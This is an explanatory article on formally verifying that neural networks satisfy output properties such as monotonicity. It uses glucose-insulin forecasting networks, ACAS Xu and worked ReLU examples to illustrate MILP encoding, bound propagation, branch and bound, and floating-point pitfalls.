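# Verifying that a neural network conforms to one output property, and to several

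## What it means for a neural network to conform to a property

Conformance verification means proving that a trained neural network obeys a stated requirement on every input in some region, including untested ones. The need for it is clearest when a network models a physical system. Engineers train such networks on recorded data and use the predictions to simulate or control a vehicle, an engine or a medical device. For example, a network trained on driving records to predict a car's speed might wrongly predict that a car at rest with zero throttle will move.

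The network's ordinary prediction error may not reveal that it violates the property, because that error is averaged over recorded driving and a slightly wrong speed for a parked car would barely change the average. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, for example, used real patient data to train three networks to forecast glucose an hour ahead in people with type 1 diabetes. The networks had nearly identical typical errors of 46, 47 and 46 milligrams per decilitre, yet two of them sometimes predicted that extra insulin would raise glucose, when insulin lowers it. A project poster by Sankaranarayanan, Heckman and colleagues, *Learning and Verifying Conformant Data-Driven Models for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore divides the validation of a learned model into separate checks of accuracy and conformance.

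### Networks, properties and specifications

For verification, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers, and it stays fixed once training is over. The network alternates between affine steps, which multiply their inputs by constant weights and add a constant, and activation functions, which transform the results nonlinearly. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a network built from affine steps and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output follows a linear formula within each one. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, begins with about the smallest possible example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1),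 which has one input and one ReLU.

A property has two parts, an input region and a condition on the output. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write it as a pair of sets, X and Y. The network f satisfies the property when f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Albarghouthi calls the two parts the precondition and the postcondition, terms that come from the verification of ordinary programs. For the parked car, X holds every input with speed zero and throttle zero, and Y holds only the output "speed zero". (A trained network would hit exactly zero only by luck, so anyone writing this property for real use would probably allow a little slack.)

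A much-studied property concerns a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. The network gives a score to each of five actions, and the aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. The property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away.

A specification is a set of properties, and a network satisfies the specification when it satisfies every property in the set. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train networks to do such tasks. A network's specification is therefore usually partial, and a network can satisfy every property in it and still do its task badly.

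### Counterexamples, tests and proofs

The margin of a property is a number computed from the network's outputs for a given input. It is non-negative exactly when the property holds for that input. Boetius and Leue call it a satisfaction function. For the aircraft, the margin is 1,500 minus the score for doing nothing, if a score of exactly 1,500 counts as acceptable. A counterexample is an input in the region with a negative margin. Verifying the property means showing that the margin is non-negative for every input in the region.

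Albarghouthi's function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) violates the property that its output never exceeds 2.98 on the region from x = −1 to x = 1. The margin, 2.98 − f(x), is 1.98 at x = 0 and 0.18 at x = 0.9, but −0.02 at x = 1. It is negative for every input above 0.99, so each of these inputs is a counterexample. They make up 0.5 per cent of the region, and a tester who draws 100 inputs uniformly at random has about a 61 per cent chance of missing all of them.

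If we relax the limit to 3, the property becomes true. 2x + 1 increases with x, and ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so no output in the region can exceed the output at x = 1, which is 3. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of passed tests can do, although a single failed test is enough to refute a property.

Sampling quickly becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. The glucose networks take seven past glucose readings and seven past insulin doses. Trying ten values for each of these fourteen inputs in every combination would take 10¹⁴ runs and still leave the values in between unchecked.

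A proof covers only the stated region. It is also usually about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks use floating-point or other machine arithmetic. Albarghouthi notes that verifiers can model machine arithmetic bit by bit, but that this takes more computation in practice, so most work uses the idealised network.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Albarghouthi uses "complete verification" for methods that translate the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it, and "approximate verification" for methods that pass a whole set of inputs through the network at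 once and compute a set that contains every possible output, and perhaps others. If everything in the computed set is permitted, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may violate the property or the estimate may be too loose, so the result is inconclusive.

Papers differ in how they use the terms "soundness" and "completeness". Boetius and Leue define soundness as reporting that a property holds if and only if it does, and completeness as always terminating. Their terminology matters mainly when a verifier has only one of the two qualities.

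### Agreement with a law and agreement with a model

So far, conformance has meant agreement with a stated law, such as "a parked car with no throttle stays parked". In an older use, an engineered system conforms when it agrees with a trusted reference model. Kushner and colleagues find this use in numerous earlier studies. For software, they cite Jan Tretmans, who developed a model-based testing approach that compares inputs and outputs, and Carmona and co-workers, whose method uses event logs. Researchers also adopted the idea for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. For these systems, Kushner and colleagues credit Abbas and co-workers with replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measured distance between system and model.

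Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) explain in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* why an engineer would want such a distance. A car maker typically designs a controller as a simple model, refines it into a detailed one and finally builds it. Checking the finished product only against the requirements that the simple model met can be difficult, because a component bought from a supplier may not be open to formal analysis and some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans. The most important reason, I think, is that nobody writes down most of what a complex system does, so a product can meet every written requirement and still misbehave.

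Requiring a system to stay close to a trusted model covers some of that unwritten behaviour, but the system also inherits the model's mistakes. The method of Abbas and colleagues searches for an input on which system and model differ too much, so it gives probabilistic assurance, not a proof. More recently, Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar applied the idea to pairs of networks in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*. They compare two neural controllers for the same machine and measure how much the machine's behaviour can differ between them.

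A network can agree with a reference model without obeying a law, and vice versa. Suppose the model correctly keeps a parked car at speed zero, and a network may differ from it by up to 0.1 metres per second. A network that predicts 0.05 metres per second for the parked car agrees with the model but breaks the law. A network that always predicts speed zero is far from an accurate model of a car, but it obeys both vehicle laws on the poster by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues: braking never raises speed, and a car on flat ground with no throttle or brakes never gains speed.

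### Properties of one run and hyperproperties

The aircraft property concerns one run of the network at a time, because the score for an input determines the margin at that input. The insulin law, as Kushner and colleagues state it, instead compares forecasts and requires that, all else equal, more insulin lower the predicted glucose. A single forecast cannot break this law, because the law does not specify what any single forecast should be.

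A requirement that compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs is a hyperproperty, and its counterexamples are pairs or larger groups of inputs. In one pair from the glucose study, the two inputs have the same glucose history and the same insulin doses, except that the dose fifteen minutes before the forecast is 0.09 units in one and 0.2 in the other. The network forecasts 287 milligrams per decilitre for the smaller dose and 313 for the larger. Either forecast might not look wrong on its own. The margin is the forecast at the smaller dose minus the forecast at the larger, here −26. Joining two copies of the network into a composite network turns the comparison into a condition on one output, so verifiers built for ordinary properties can still check it.

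A formal definition of monotonicity, the general form of the insulin law, needs to include the condition "all else equal". Boetius and Leue define monotonicity over pairs of inputs in which one chosen number is at least as large in the second input as in the first. Their printed definition leaves the other numbers free to differ. Read literally, it forbids the output to depend on those other numbers at all. Two inputs that agree on the chosen number satisfy the condition in either order, so their outputs would have to be equal. The intended requirement is clear enough, but a verifier would check the formula as written.

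Everyday wording can also leave it unclear which kind of requirement someone means, and a network may satisfy one reading but not the other. For example, "Braking must never cause speed to increase" could mean that whenever the brakes are on, the next speed is no higher than the current one, which a single run can violate. It could also mean that harder braking never gives a higher speed than gentler braking from the same state, which takes two runs to violate.

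Robustness requires that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. It can be an ordinary property or a hyperproperty, depending on which inputs it covers. Boetius and Leue consider a classifier and one known image, where every slightly altered copy must get the same label as the original. Since that label is known in advance, one run on an altered copy decides whether it is a counterexample, so this is an ordinary property. Over the whole input space, there is no known label to compare with, so identifying a counterexample takes two runs and the requirement becomes a hyperproperty. It also becomes far too strict, because a chain of small steps can link any two images, so all images would need the same label. Boetius and Leue therefore consider weaker versions, one of which limits how much the scores may change.

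### What counts as a single output property

A single output property is one requirement, usually on one output number. The glucose networks have only one output, and the aircraft property concerns one of five scores. Requiring a classifier to label a certain set of images "seven" involves all the class scores, but it is still one requirement with one margin, which is the score for seven minus the highest other score.

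One law in a textbook may correspond to several such properties of a network. For example, the glucose networks receive seven insulin doses, recorded five minutes apart, and "insulin lowers glucose" means that an extra dose at any of the seven positions must not raise the forecast. Kushner and colleagues check each position separately, so they verify the law as seven single properties.

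## How a single property is checked

To check the insulin law at one dose position, Kushner and colleagues consider the most that a small extra dose can raise the forecast. The law holds at that position exactly when this maximum is zero. The hard part is finding the maximum, or at least a guaranteed upper limit on it, over infinitely many inputs.

### Small steps instead of a derivative

A differentiable function never increases on an interval if its derivative is never positive there. A ReLU network has no derivative where two of its linear pieces meet, so Kushner and colleagues use a definition that does without one. They fix a step limit δ greater than zero and call a function F δ-monotonically decreasing in its input xⱼ over a region D if

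F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ) ≥ F(x₁, …, xⱼ + s, …, xₙ)

for every input in D and every s from 0 to δ that keeps the raised input inside D. In other words, raising xⱼ by up to δ while the other inputs stay the same never raises the output. For the glucose networks δ is 0.1 units of insulin, slightly more than the background doses that a pump delivers between meals.

If small steps never raise the output, larger ones cannot either, provided that the permitted values of xⱼ form an interval. For example, four steps of 0.0875 units lead from a dose of 1 unit to a dose of 1.35. The forecast does not rise at any of these steps, so it is no higher at 1.35 than at 1. More generally, the gap between any two doses a < b can be divided into n equal steps of length h = (b − a)/n, with n large enough that h is at most δ. Then F(a) ≥ F(a + h) ≥ F(a + 2h) ≥ … ≥ F(b).

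The argument fails if any intermediate doses lie outside the region. Suppose a pump could deliver either 0 to 0.1 units or 1 to 5 units, but nothing in between. No step of 0.1 would cross the gap, so a network could pass the check and still forecast more glucose after 1 unit than after 0.1. Kushner and colleagues therefore warn that δ-monotonicity does not imply monotonicity when the region is disconnected. Connectedness alone is not enough for the argument, because a straight line between the two arms of a U-shaped region passes outside it.

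Convex regions avoid the problem because they contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. The region in the glucose study is convex because linear inequalities define it. Glucose readings lie between 40 and 400 milligrams per decilitre, and consecutive readings differ by at most 25. The dose under test lies between 0 and 5 units, and every other dose lies between 0 and 0.1. A successful check with steps of 0.1 therefore proves that the forecast never rises as the dose at that position increases from 0 to 5 units.

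### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5)

Here g is a past glucose reading and i is a past insulin dose, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, and y is the forecast. The formula is an invented example, not a trained model. The first term correctly falls as insulin rises, until i reaches g, and then stays at zero. The second term is a flaw that makes the forecast rise with insulin once i exceeds 0.5.

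At high glucose, the first term keeps the flaw from showing. With g = 0.9, raising i from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the forecast from 0.34 to 0.28. With g = 0.2, the first term is zero at both doses, and the same increase in insulin raises the forecast from 0.04 to 0.08. This violates the insulin law, and a verifier should detect it.

### Two copies and one difference

Kushner and colleagues place two identical copies of the network side by side to form a composite network. The copies share every input except the one under test, which is larger in the second copy by an amount ε between 0 and δ. A final subtraction produces the composite network's only output, z. For the example network,

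z = y(g, i + ε) − y(g, i), with 0 ≤ ε ≤ 0.1 and i + ε ≤ 1.

Here z is the margin of the insulin law with its sign reversed, so a positive z means that extra insulin raised the forecast. Kushner and colleagues state as a lemma that the network is δ-monotonically decreasing in the tested input if the maximum of z is not positive.

In the example, the term ReLU(g − i) never raises z, because extra insulin never increases g − i. The term 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5) raises z by at most 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. At g = 0.2, i = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the first term contributes nothing and the second contributes the full 0.04, so the maximum of z is 0.04 and the property is false. A larger δ would give a larger maximum (0.2 for δ = 0.5), but on an interval it cannot change whether the maximum is positive.

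When ε = 0, the two copies receive the same input and z is zero. The maximum of z therefore cannot be negative, and the property holds only if the maximum is exactly zero. A verifier that establishes an upper limit of 0.001 has not proved the property, even if the true maximum is zero.

Researchers who verify ordinary software call this use of two copies self-composition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applies it to classifiers. The two copies take separate inputs, and a condition selects which pairs to compare. Two nearby inputs must get the same label only if the network's confidence in its label for one of them exceeds a threshold. This exempts pairs on the border between two classes, where the label has to change. The confidence comes from softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Existing verifiers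 did not support softmax, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with linear bounds. The insulin check is simpler because one subtraction expresses the whole comparison.

### Encoding a ReLU exactly

The composite network is an ordinary network with one output, so any range estimation method can bound z. Kushner and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Affine steps are already linear, but each ReLU needs an extra variable, a, which must be 0 or 1.

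Suppose v = ReLU(x), and x is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The standard encoding has four constraints:

- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ x
- v ≤ u·a
- v ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force v = x, and the ReLU is active. If a = 0, the first and third force v = 0, and the ReLU is inactive. For example, ReLU(i − 0.5) has l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. At i = 0.6, setting a = 1 gives v = 0.1, the correct output. Setting a = 0 would require v to be at least 0.1 and at most 0, so the solver has to reject that choice.

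The composite example network has four ReLUs, so the 0–1 variables have sixteen settings. Only nine can occur; for instance, ReLU(g − i − ε) cannot be active while ReLU(g − i) is inactive. A solver that maximises z over all the settings returns 0.04, along with values of g, i and ε that produce it. Kushner and colleagues obtained their pairs of glucose forecasts this way.

Handing the whole maximisation to a MILP solver can be slow. *Sherlock*, by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, describes an earlier tool from an overlapping group that alternates between two kinds of search. The tool starts at a random input and follows the slope of the network uphill until the output stops improving. It then uses the MILP solver only to check whether any input improves on that output by more than a small tolerance. If so, the climb restarts from that input, and if not, the current value plus the tolerance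 is a guaranteed upper limit. On a network of 3,057 neurons, this took 1 hour and 7 minutes on a single processor core, compared with 15 hours for one large MILP problem. However, the one large problem was quicker on a network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons.

### Passing bounds through the network

The MILP encoding needs the limits l and u for every ReLU. Bound propagation finds them with little computation, and it can sometimes prove a property without any solver.

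The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's value. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit. To get the lower limit, it swaps the two input limits. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the example network, g − i lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(g − i) lies between 0 and 1. The value of i − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second term lies between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.2. The true maximum of y is 1, at g = 1 and i = 0. The interval is too wide because y could reach 1.2 only if i were 0 (no insulin) in the first term and 1 (the maximum dose) in the second.

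The error is far worse for z. If each copy's output is between 0 and 1.2, we can conclude only that the difference z is at most 1.2, which is thirty times the true maximum. For z to be that large, one copy would have to output 1.2 and the other 0 on almost identical inputs. The intervals don't capture that the copies share g and nearly share i. Making ε smaller doesn't tighten the bound, which is still 1.2 at ε = 0, when the copies are identical and z is always zero.

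*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the same loss without any ReLU. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding these intervals gives bounds of −4 and 4 for the sum of the two expressions, but that sum equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each number with linear functions of the network's original inputs, not with constants. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, replaces each ReLU whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0 with two straight lines:

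λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), where λ is any slope from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. It is also the upper bound we get if we relax the MILP encoding by letting a take any value between 0 and 1.

An upper bound on z needs upper lines for the second copy and lower lines for the first, because z subtracts the first copy. The upper lines are

- ReLU(g − i − ε) ≤ 0.5(g − i − ε + 1)
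- ReLU(i + ε − 0.5) ≤ 0.5(i + ε)

and with λ = 0.5 the lower lines are

- ReLU(g − i) ≥ 0.5(g − i)
- ReLU(i − 0.5) ≥ 0.5(i − 0.5).

Substituting all four gives z ≤ 0.6 − 0.3ε. The terms in g and i cancel, as they should when the two copies share them. The right-hand side is at most 0.6, which is half the interval bound but fifteen times the true maximum of z. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, but here no choice of slopes brings it below 0.6.

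### Splitting the problem

An upper limit of 0.6 is inconclusive, so branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It can cut the input region into smaller boxes or split on a ReLU, treating it as active in one case and inactive in the other. A case is finished when its bound proves the property there. If a bound fails to prove the property and the inputs that produced it are a real counterexample, the whole search stops.

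For the example network, we first split on ReLU(i − 0.5). When i ≥ 0.5, this ReLU is active in both copies, and they contribute a total of exactly 0.4ε to z. The largest possible value of g − i also falls from 1 to 0.5, which tightens the lines for the other two ReLUs and lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.34. We then split on ReLU(g − i). When g ≤ i, this ReLU is zero in both copies, so z = 0.4ε. No approximation remains, and the maximum is 0.04. Running the network at g = 0.2 with doses of 0.6 and 0.7 confirms the rise, so the verifier can report a counterexample and ignore the other cases.

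The same procedure gives a proof if we restrict insulin to the range from 0 to 0.5, where the flawed term is always zero. The property is then true, but linear bounds alone give only z ≤ 1/3. Splitting settles it in three cases:

- If g ≤ i, both remaining ReLUs are inactive and z = 0.
- If g ≥ i + ε, both are active and z = −ε.
- If g lies between i and i + ε, only the first copy's ReLU is active and z = −(g − i).

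None of these values is positive, so the insulin law holds throughout the restricted region.

When a property is false, the order in which the verifier examines the cases can greatly affect how long it takes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network whose output plus 2.5 must never be negative. The first lower bound is −2.1, but the input behind it satisfies the property, so this is a false alarm. Splitting produces two more false alarms, with bounds of −2 and −1.8. The paper's method splits the case with the bound of −2 first, because it appears to be further from satisfying the property, and finds a real counterexample inside. Examining the cases in the order they were created would have taken two more bound calculations. On 690 problems with image classifiers, the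 method was up to 80 times as fast as existing ones, and it helped most when the property was false. If the property is true, the verifier has to finish every case, so reordering them saves little.

Proving a true property takes less computation if each case has tighter bounds. In the example, the bound fell from 0.6 to 0.34 partly because the range of g − i was recalculated after the split. With the old range of −1 to 1, the bound would have been 0.5. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing tools usually keep the ranges they computed at the start, because recomputing them for every neuron in every case takes too long. Their method uses the inequalities that each split creates, such as i ≥ 0.5, to shrink the box of possible inputs, and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For one network with several thousand neurons, this could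 take 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation. On some problems, the method removed 96 per cent of the cases.

### Which methods are complete, and what that costs

Every method described so far is sound. Interval and linear bounds alone are incomplete. In the restricted example, linear bounds could not prove a true property. MILP is complete for ReLU networks, at least with a solver that computes exactly. Branch and bound is also complete if it splits on ReLUs, because there are finitely many of them, and once the verifier has fixed each one as active or inactive, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy.

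Splitting only the input region gives no such guarantee for monotonicity. In the restricted example, any box that crosses the line g = i has a slightly positive linear bound, however small the box. The true maximum is zero, so the verifier would keep splitting boxes forever.

A complete verifier may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases when n ReLUs are undecided. The composite network has twice as many ReLUs as the original, which squares this worst-case number. No known method avoids exponential growth on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a claimed counterexample is easy to check, but an algorithm that always found one quickly would also solve a large family of hard problems quickly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the proof to the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. The proof translates a logic puzzle called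 3-SAT into a network.

A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems built by translating such puzzles into neural networks. Each network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has one hidden ReLU for each clause, plus two for each variable.

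ReLUs that fit this count are easy to find. For the clause above, ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) equals 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. One output can therefore be 1 minus the sum of these terms, which reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which are not truth values. For each variable A, the expression ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so a second output can add up these expressions and will be zero only when every variable is 0 or 1. The property to check is that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is zero. Any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would be fast on all 3-SAT puzzles.

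This describes the worst case. Many trained networks, which are not built to encode logic puzzles, are much easier to verify than their size suggests.

### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives the best public picture of what verifiers can do. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools received a final rank in 2025, on 25 sets of problems. A tool gained 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits within each set could total at most six hours. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors and had also won every year since 2021. NeuralSAT, which uses techniques from solvers for logic puzzles, came second, and PyRAT third. The next round was scheduled for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon, so this order may have changed since.

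The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGGNet-16, an image classifier, and its problems ranged from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 input values. Its inclusion does not mean that verifiers can prove any given property of a network that size. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. On one processor core, Sherlock took about three and a half minutes on a network of 6,845 neurons but almost six hours on one of 3,822.

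The aircraft networks from the previous section, known as ACAS Xu, illustrate the progress. The 45 networks have 300 neurons each, and the competition uses 186 combinations of network and property. When researchers first attempted these problems, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each combination.

The competition also includes monotonicity properties. Collins Aerospace contributed networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. One of their properties is monotonicity for shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from a given sensor record. Another set includes networks that predict how many database entries match a query, and these must give a larger output for a larger input. The basic glucose network is much smaller, with two layers of eight neurons and about 200 parameters, so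 its composite network has only 32 ReLUs.

Memory is often the obstacle to verifying very wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights alone of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons fill about 4 gigabytes. They tried two ways of spreading the work over two graphics processors. The first divided both the weights and the bound calculations, which halved peak memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. The second divided only the stored weights, which left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and neither method divides them.

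Verifiers can have bugs, so the competition also includes problems with known answers. Every property in one set, SoundnessBench, is false, but the usual search methods have trouble finding the counterexamples. If a verifier reports a proof of one of these properties, it probably has a bug.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, unlike the idealised network in most proofs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rounding can make even a single activation function non-monotonic. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds 1 + |x| up and the larger denominator outweighs the larger numerator.

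Manino and colleagues point out that rounding errors can build up over a whole network, although an error in the eighth decimal place would be harmless in a glucose forecast. They cite studies in which the errors were large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. The result also depends on the order in which a program adds numbers, and the usual file formats for networks do not specify that order. The competition's organisers partly deal with this for counterexamples by running each disputed one through a standard program and looking at the output, but there is no equally simple test for a proof.

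One remedy is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its actual arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight leading software verifiers on 912 such problems, ranging from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the problems and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, the actual arithmetic can be verified only for very small networks, while large ones can be verified only in an idealised form.

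Monotonicity checks are especially sensitive to rounding, because the maximum of z is exactly zero even when the property holds. An engineer could accept a small rise, but that weakens the argument that chains small steps together. In the glucose study, fifty steps of 0.1 units cover the range from 0 to 5, so a permitted rise of 1 milligram per decilitre per step could add up to 50 over the whole range. Setting δ to 5 would avoid the accumulation, because a single step would then cover any pair of doses, but the two copies would have less in common and the bounds on z would probably be looser.

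## What single-property checks have found in learned models of physical systems

The insulin law matters because an artificial pancreas uses glucose forecasts to decide how much insulin to deliver. The device combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose, and researchers have proposed neural networks to make the forecasts. Kushner and colleagues warn that if glucose is already low and the network forecasts that more insulin will raise it, the algorithm may deliver more. Very low glucose can cause coma or death. When the study appeared in 2020, no commercial pump could deliver glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, so the device could not undo such a mistake. The person had to notice the problem and, for example, drink some juice.

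### How meals can teach a network the wrong sign

The networks in the study take as input only the glucose readings and insulin doses of the past 30 minutes. They get no information about meals, which are hard to record reliably.

People with type 1 diabetes usually take a large dose of insulin (a bolus) before they eat. The food soon raises their glucose, but the insulin takes 60 to 120 minutes to lower it visibly. If a meal adds 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) within an hour and the bolus removes 10, glucose ends up 50 mg/dL higher than it would have been without either. A network given the bolus but not the meal as input can fit such records by learning that insulin raises glucose.

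Correction boluses, which people take to bring down high glucose, have the opposite effect on training because glucose usually falls after them. A network could therefore learn the right sign at high glucose and the wrong sign elsewhere. The example network behaves like this, as its flaw appears at g = 0.2 but not at g = 0.9.

Kushner and colleagues offer the link between meals and boluses as a possible explanation but do not test it separately. They removed every sequence with a meal between the last input and the time of the forecast, which should have weakened the effect. However, a meal during the 30 minutes of history, or an unlogged one, could still have affected the training data.

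### Three networks with almost the same error

The data came from people who wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump at home during a clinical trial, for an average of about 38 days each. The paper gives the number of subjects as 24 in one place and 29 in another. Kushner and colleagues used 80 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing. They separated the two sets by at least three hours, because glucose readings taken close together are too similar for a fair test.

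M1 is the basic two-layer network. M2 splits the first layer into two parts, one for glucose and one for insulin, which meet only in the second layer. This imitates physiological models, which first calculate how much insulin is active in the body and then its effect on glucose. M3 keeps this split and adds a constraint on the weights that forces the forecast to obey the insulin law. The following table compares the three with a baseline that forecasts no change in glucose.

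| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | Insulin law |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 46 | 63% | Violated |
| M2 | 47 | 62% | Violated |
| M3 | 46 | 61% | Proved |
| No change | 56 | 58% | Holds, because the forecast ignores insulin |

In M3, the product of the weights along each path from an insulin input to the output must be zero or negative. ReLUs never reverse the direction of a change, so extra insulin can then only lower the forecast or leave it unchanged. To satisfy this rule, Kushner and colleagues require the weights on the insulin inputs to be zero or negative and all weights in later layers to be zero or positive. Whenever a training step gives a weight the wrong sign, the training program resets it to zero.

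The example network, y = ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), breaks this rule. The path from i through the first ReLU has the product −1 × 1 = −1, which is allowed, but the path through the second has 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Setting the weight on i in the second ReLU to zero turns the second term into 0.4·ReLU(−0.5), which is zero. The network becomes y = ReLU(g − i), which satisfies the insulin law.

The rule is stricter than the law. For example, the original network satisfies the law when g = 1, because above i = 0.5 the first term falls faster than the second rises. M3's rule also makes the network a convex function of its inputs, as is any ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative after the first layer. Each additional 0.1 units of insulin therefore lowers the forecast by no more than the previous 0.1 units did. That may be realistic, but the insulin law doesn't require it.

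### What the check found

M1 and M2 both violate the law that more insulin should not raise the predicted glucose level. In the worst case, increasing one dose by 0.1 units raises the forecast by about 25 mg/dL. The most sensitive input is M2's dose from 15 minutes before the forecast, with a rise equivalent to 250 mg/dL per unit of insulin. Splitting the first layer to imitate physiology was therefore not enough to make the network obey the law.

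M3 passed at all seven dose positions. Its weights already guarantee this result, so the solver mainly confirmed that the rule was implemented correctly. The guarantee barely reduced accuracy.

The counterexample in the first section, with forecasts of 287 and 313 mg/dL, came from M2. Its glucose history is 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77. Almost every reading differs from the previous one by 25, the largest change that the input region allows. MILP solvers typically return inputs like this because the maximum often lies at a corner of the region, where several constraints reach their limits at once. Kushner and colleagues acknowledge that patients' readings seldom follow such a pattern. They also consider the insulin history unrealistic, because it contains zero doses while glucose is near the top of the normal range. It therefore remained unclear whether the networks would violate the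 law on realistic inputs.

### The same check on recorded glucose histories

Kushner and colleagues ran the check on each of 10,800 glucose histories from the trial data. They fixed the seven glucose readings at their recorded values and let the solver choose only the insulin doses, within the same limits as before. The largest rises were nearly the same as in the first check.

One of the new counterexamples for M2 uses the recorded readings 81, 79, 77, 76, 75, 72 and 43, with doses of 0.1, 0, 0, 0.21, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 units. The network forecasts 181.4 mg/dL for these inputs. Raising the fourth dose from 0.21 to 0.31 increases the forecast to 207.7, so the margin is 181.4 − 207.7 = −26.3.

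The last reading in this history is 29 mg/dL lower than the one before it, which is more than the 25 mg/dL that the first check allowed. The first check therefore excluded a history that a real sensor recorded, but included zigzags that patients hardly ever produce.

Kushner and colleagues conclude that the violations are not edge cases, but I think their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They report the largest rise over all 10,800 histories, which could come from a single history, so it doesn't show how many histories led to a violation. The solver also chose the doses, so perhaps no patient ever had this combination of glucose and insulin.

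They also repeated the original check separately for low, normal and high glucose, with a limit of 15 mg/dL on the change between readings. M1 and M2 violated the law in all three ranges, but the violations were much smaller between 180 and 300 mg/dL than at lower levels. This fits the bolus explanation, because correction boluses are most common at high glucose. The amount of data may also matter, since 48 per cent of the training readings were above 180 and only 6 per cent were below 70. Acting on the wrong sign would be most dangerous at low glucose.

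The size of a violation depends partly on how the input region is defined. Tightening the limit on glucose changes from 25 to 15 mg/dL reduced M2's largest rise by about 15 mg/dL but barely affected M1's. Changing the largest permitted insulin dose made no difference, because the worst cases occur at small doses.

### What the insulin check leaves untested

The check tests only the direction of insulin's effect, so a forecast that ignores insulin altogether passes, as the no-change baseline shows. M3 could severely underestimate insulin's effect and still pass. An algorithm that relied on such a model might deliver too much insulin, the same danger the law was supposed to prevent.

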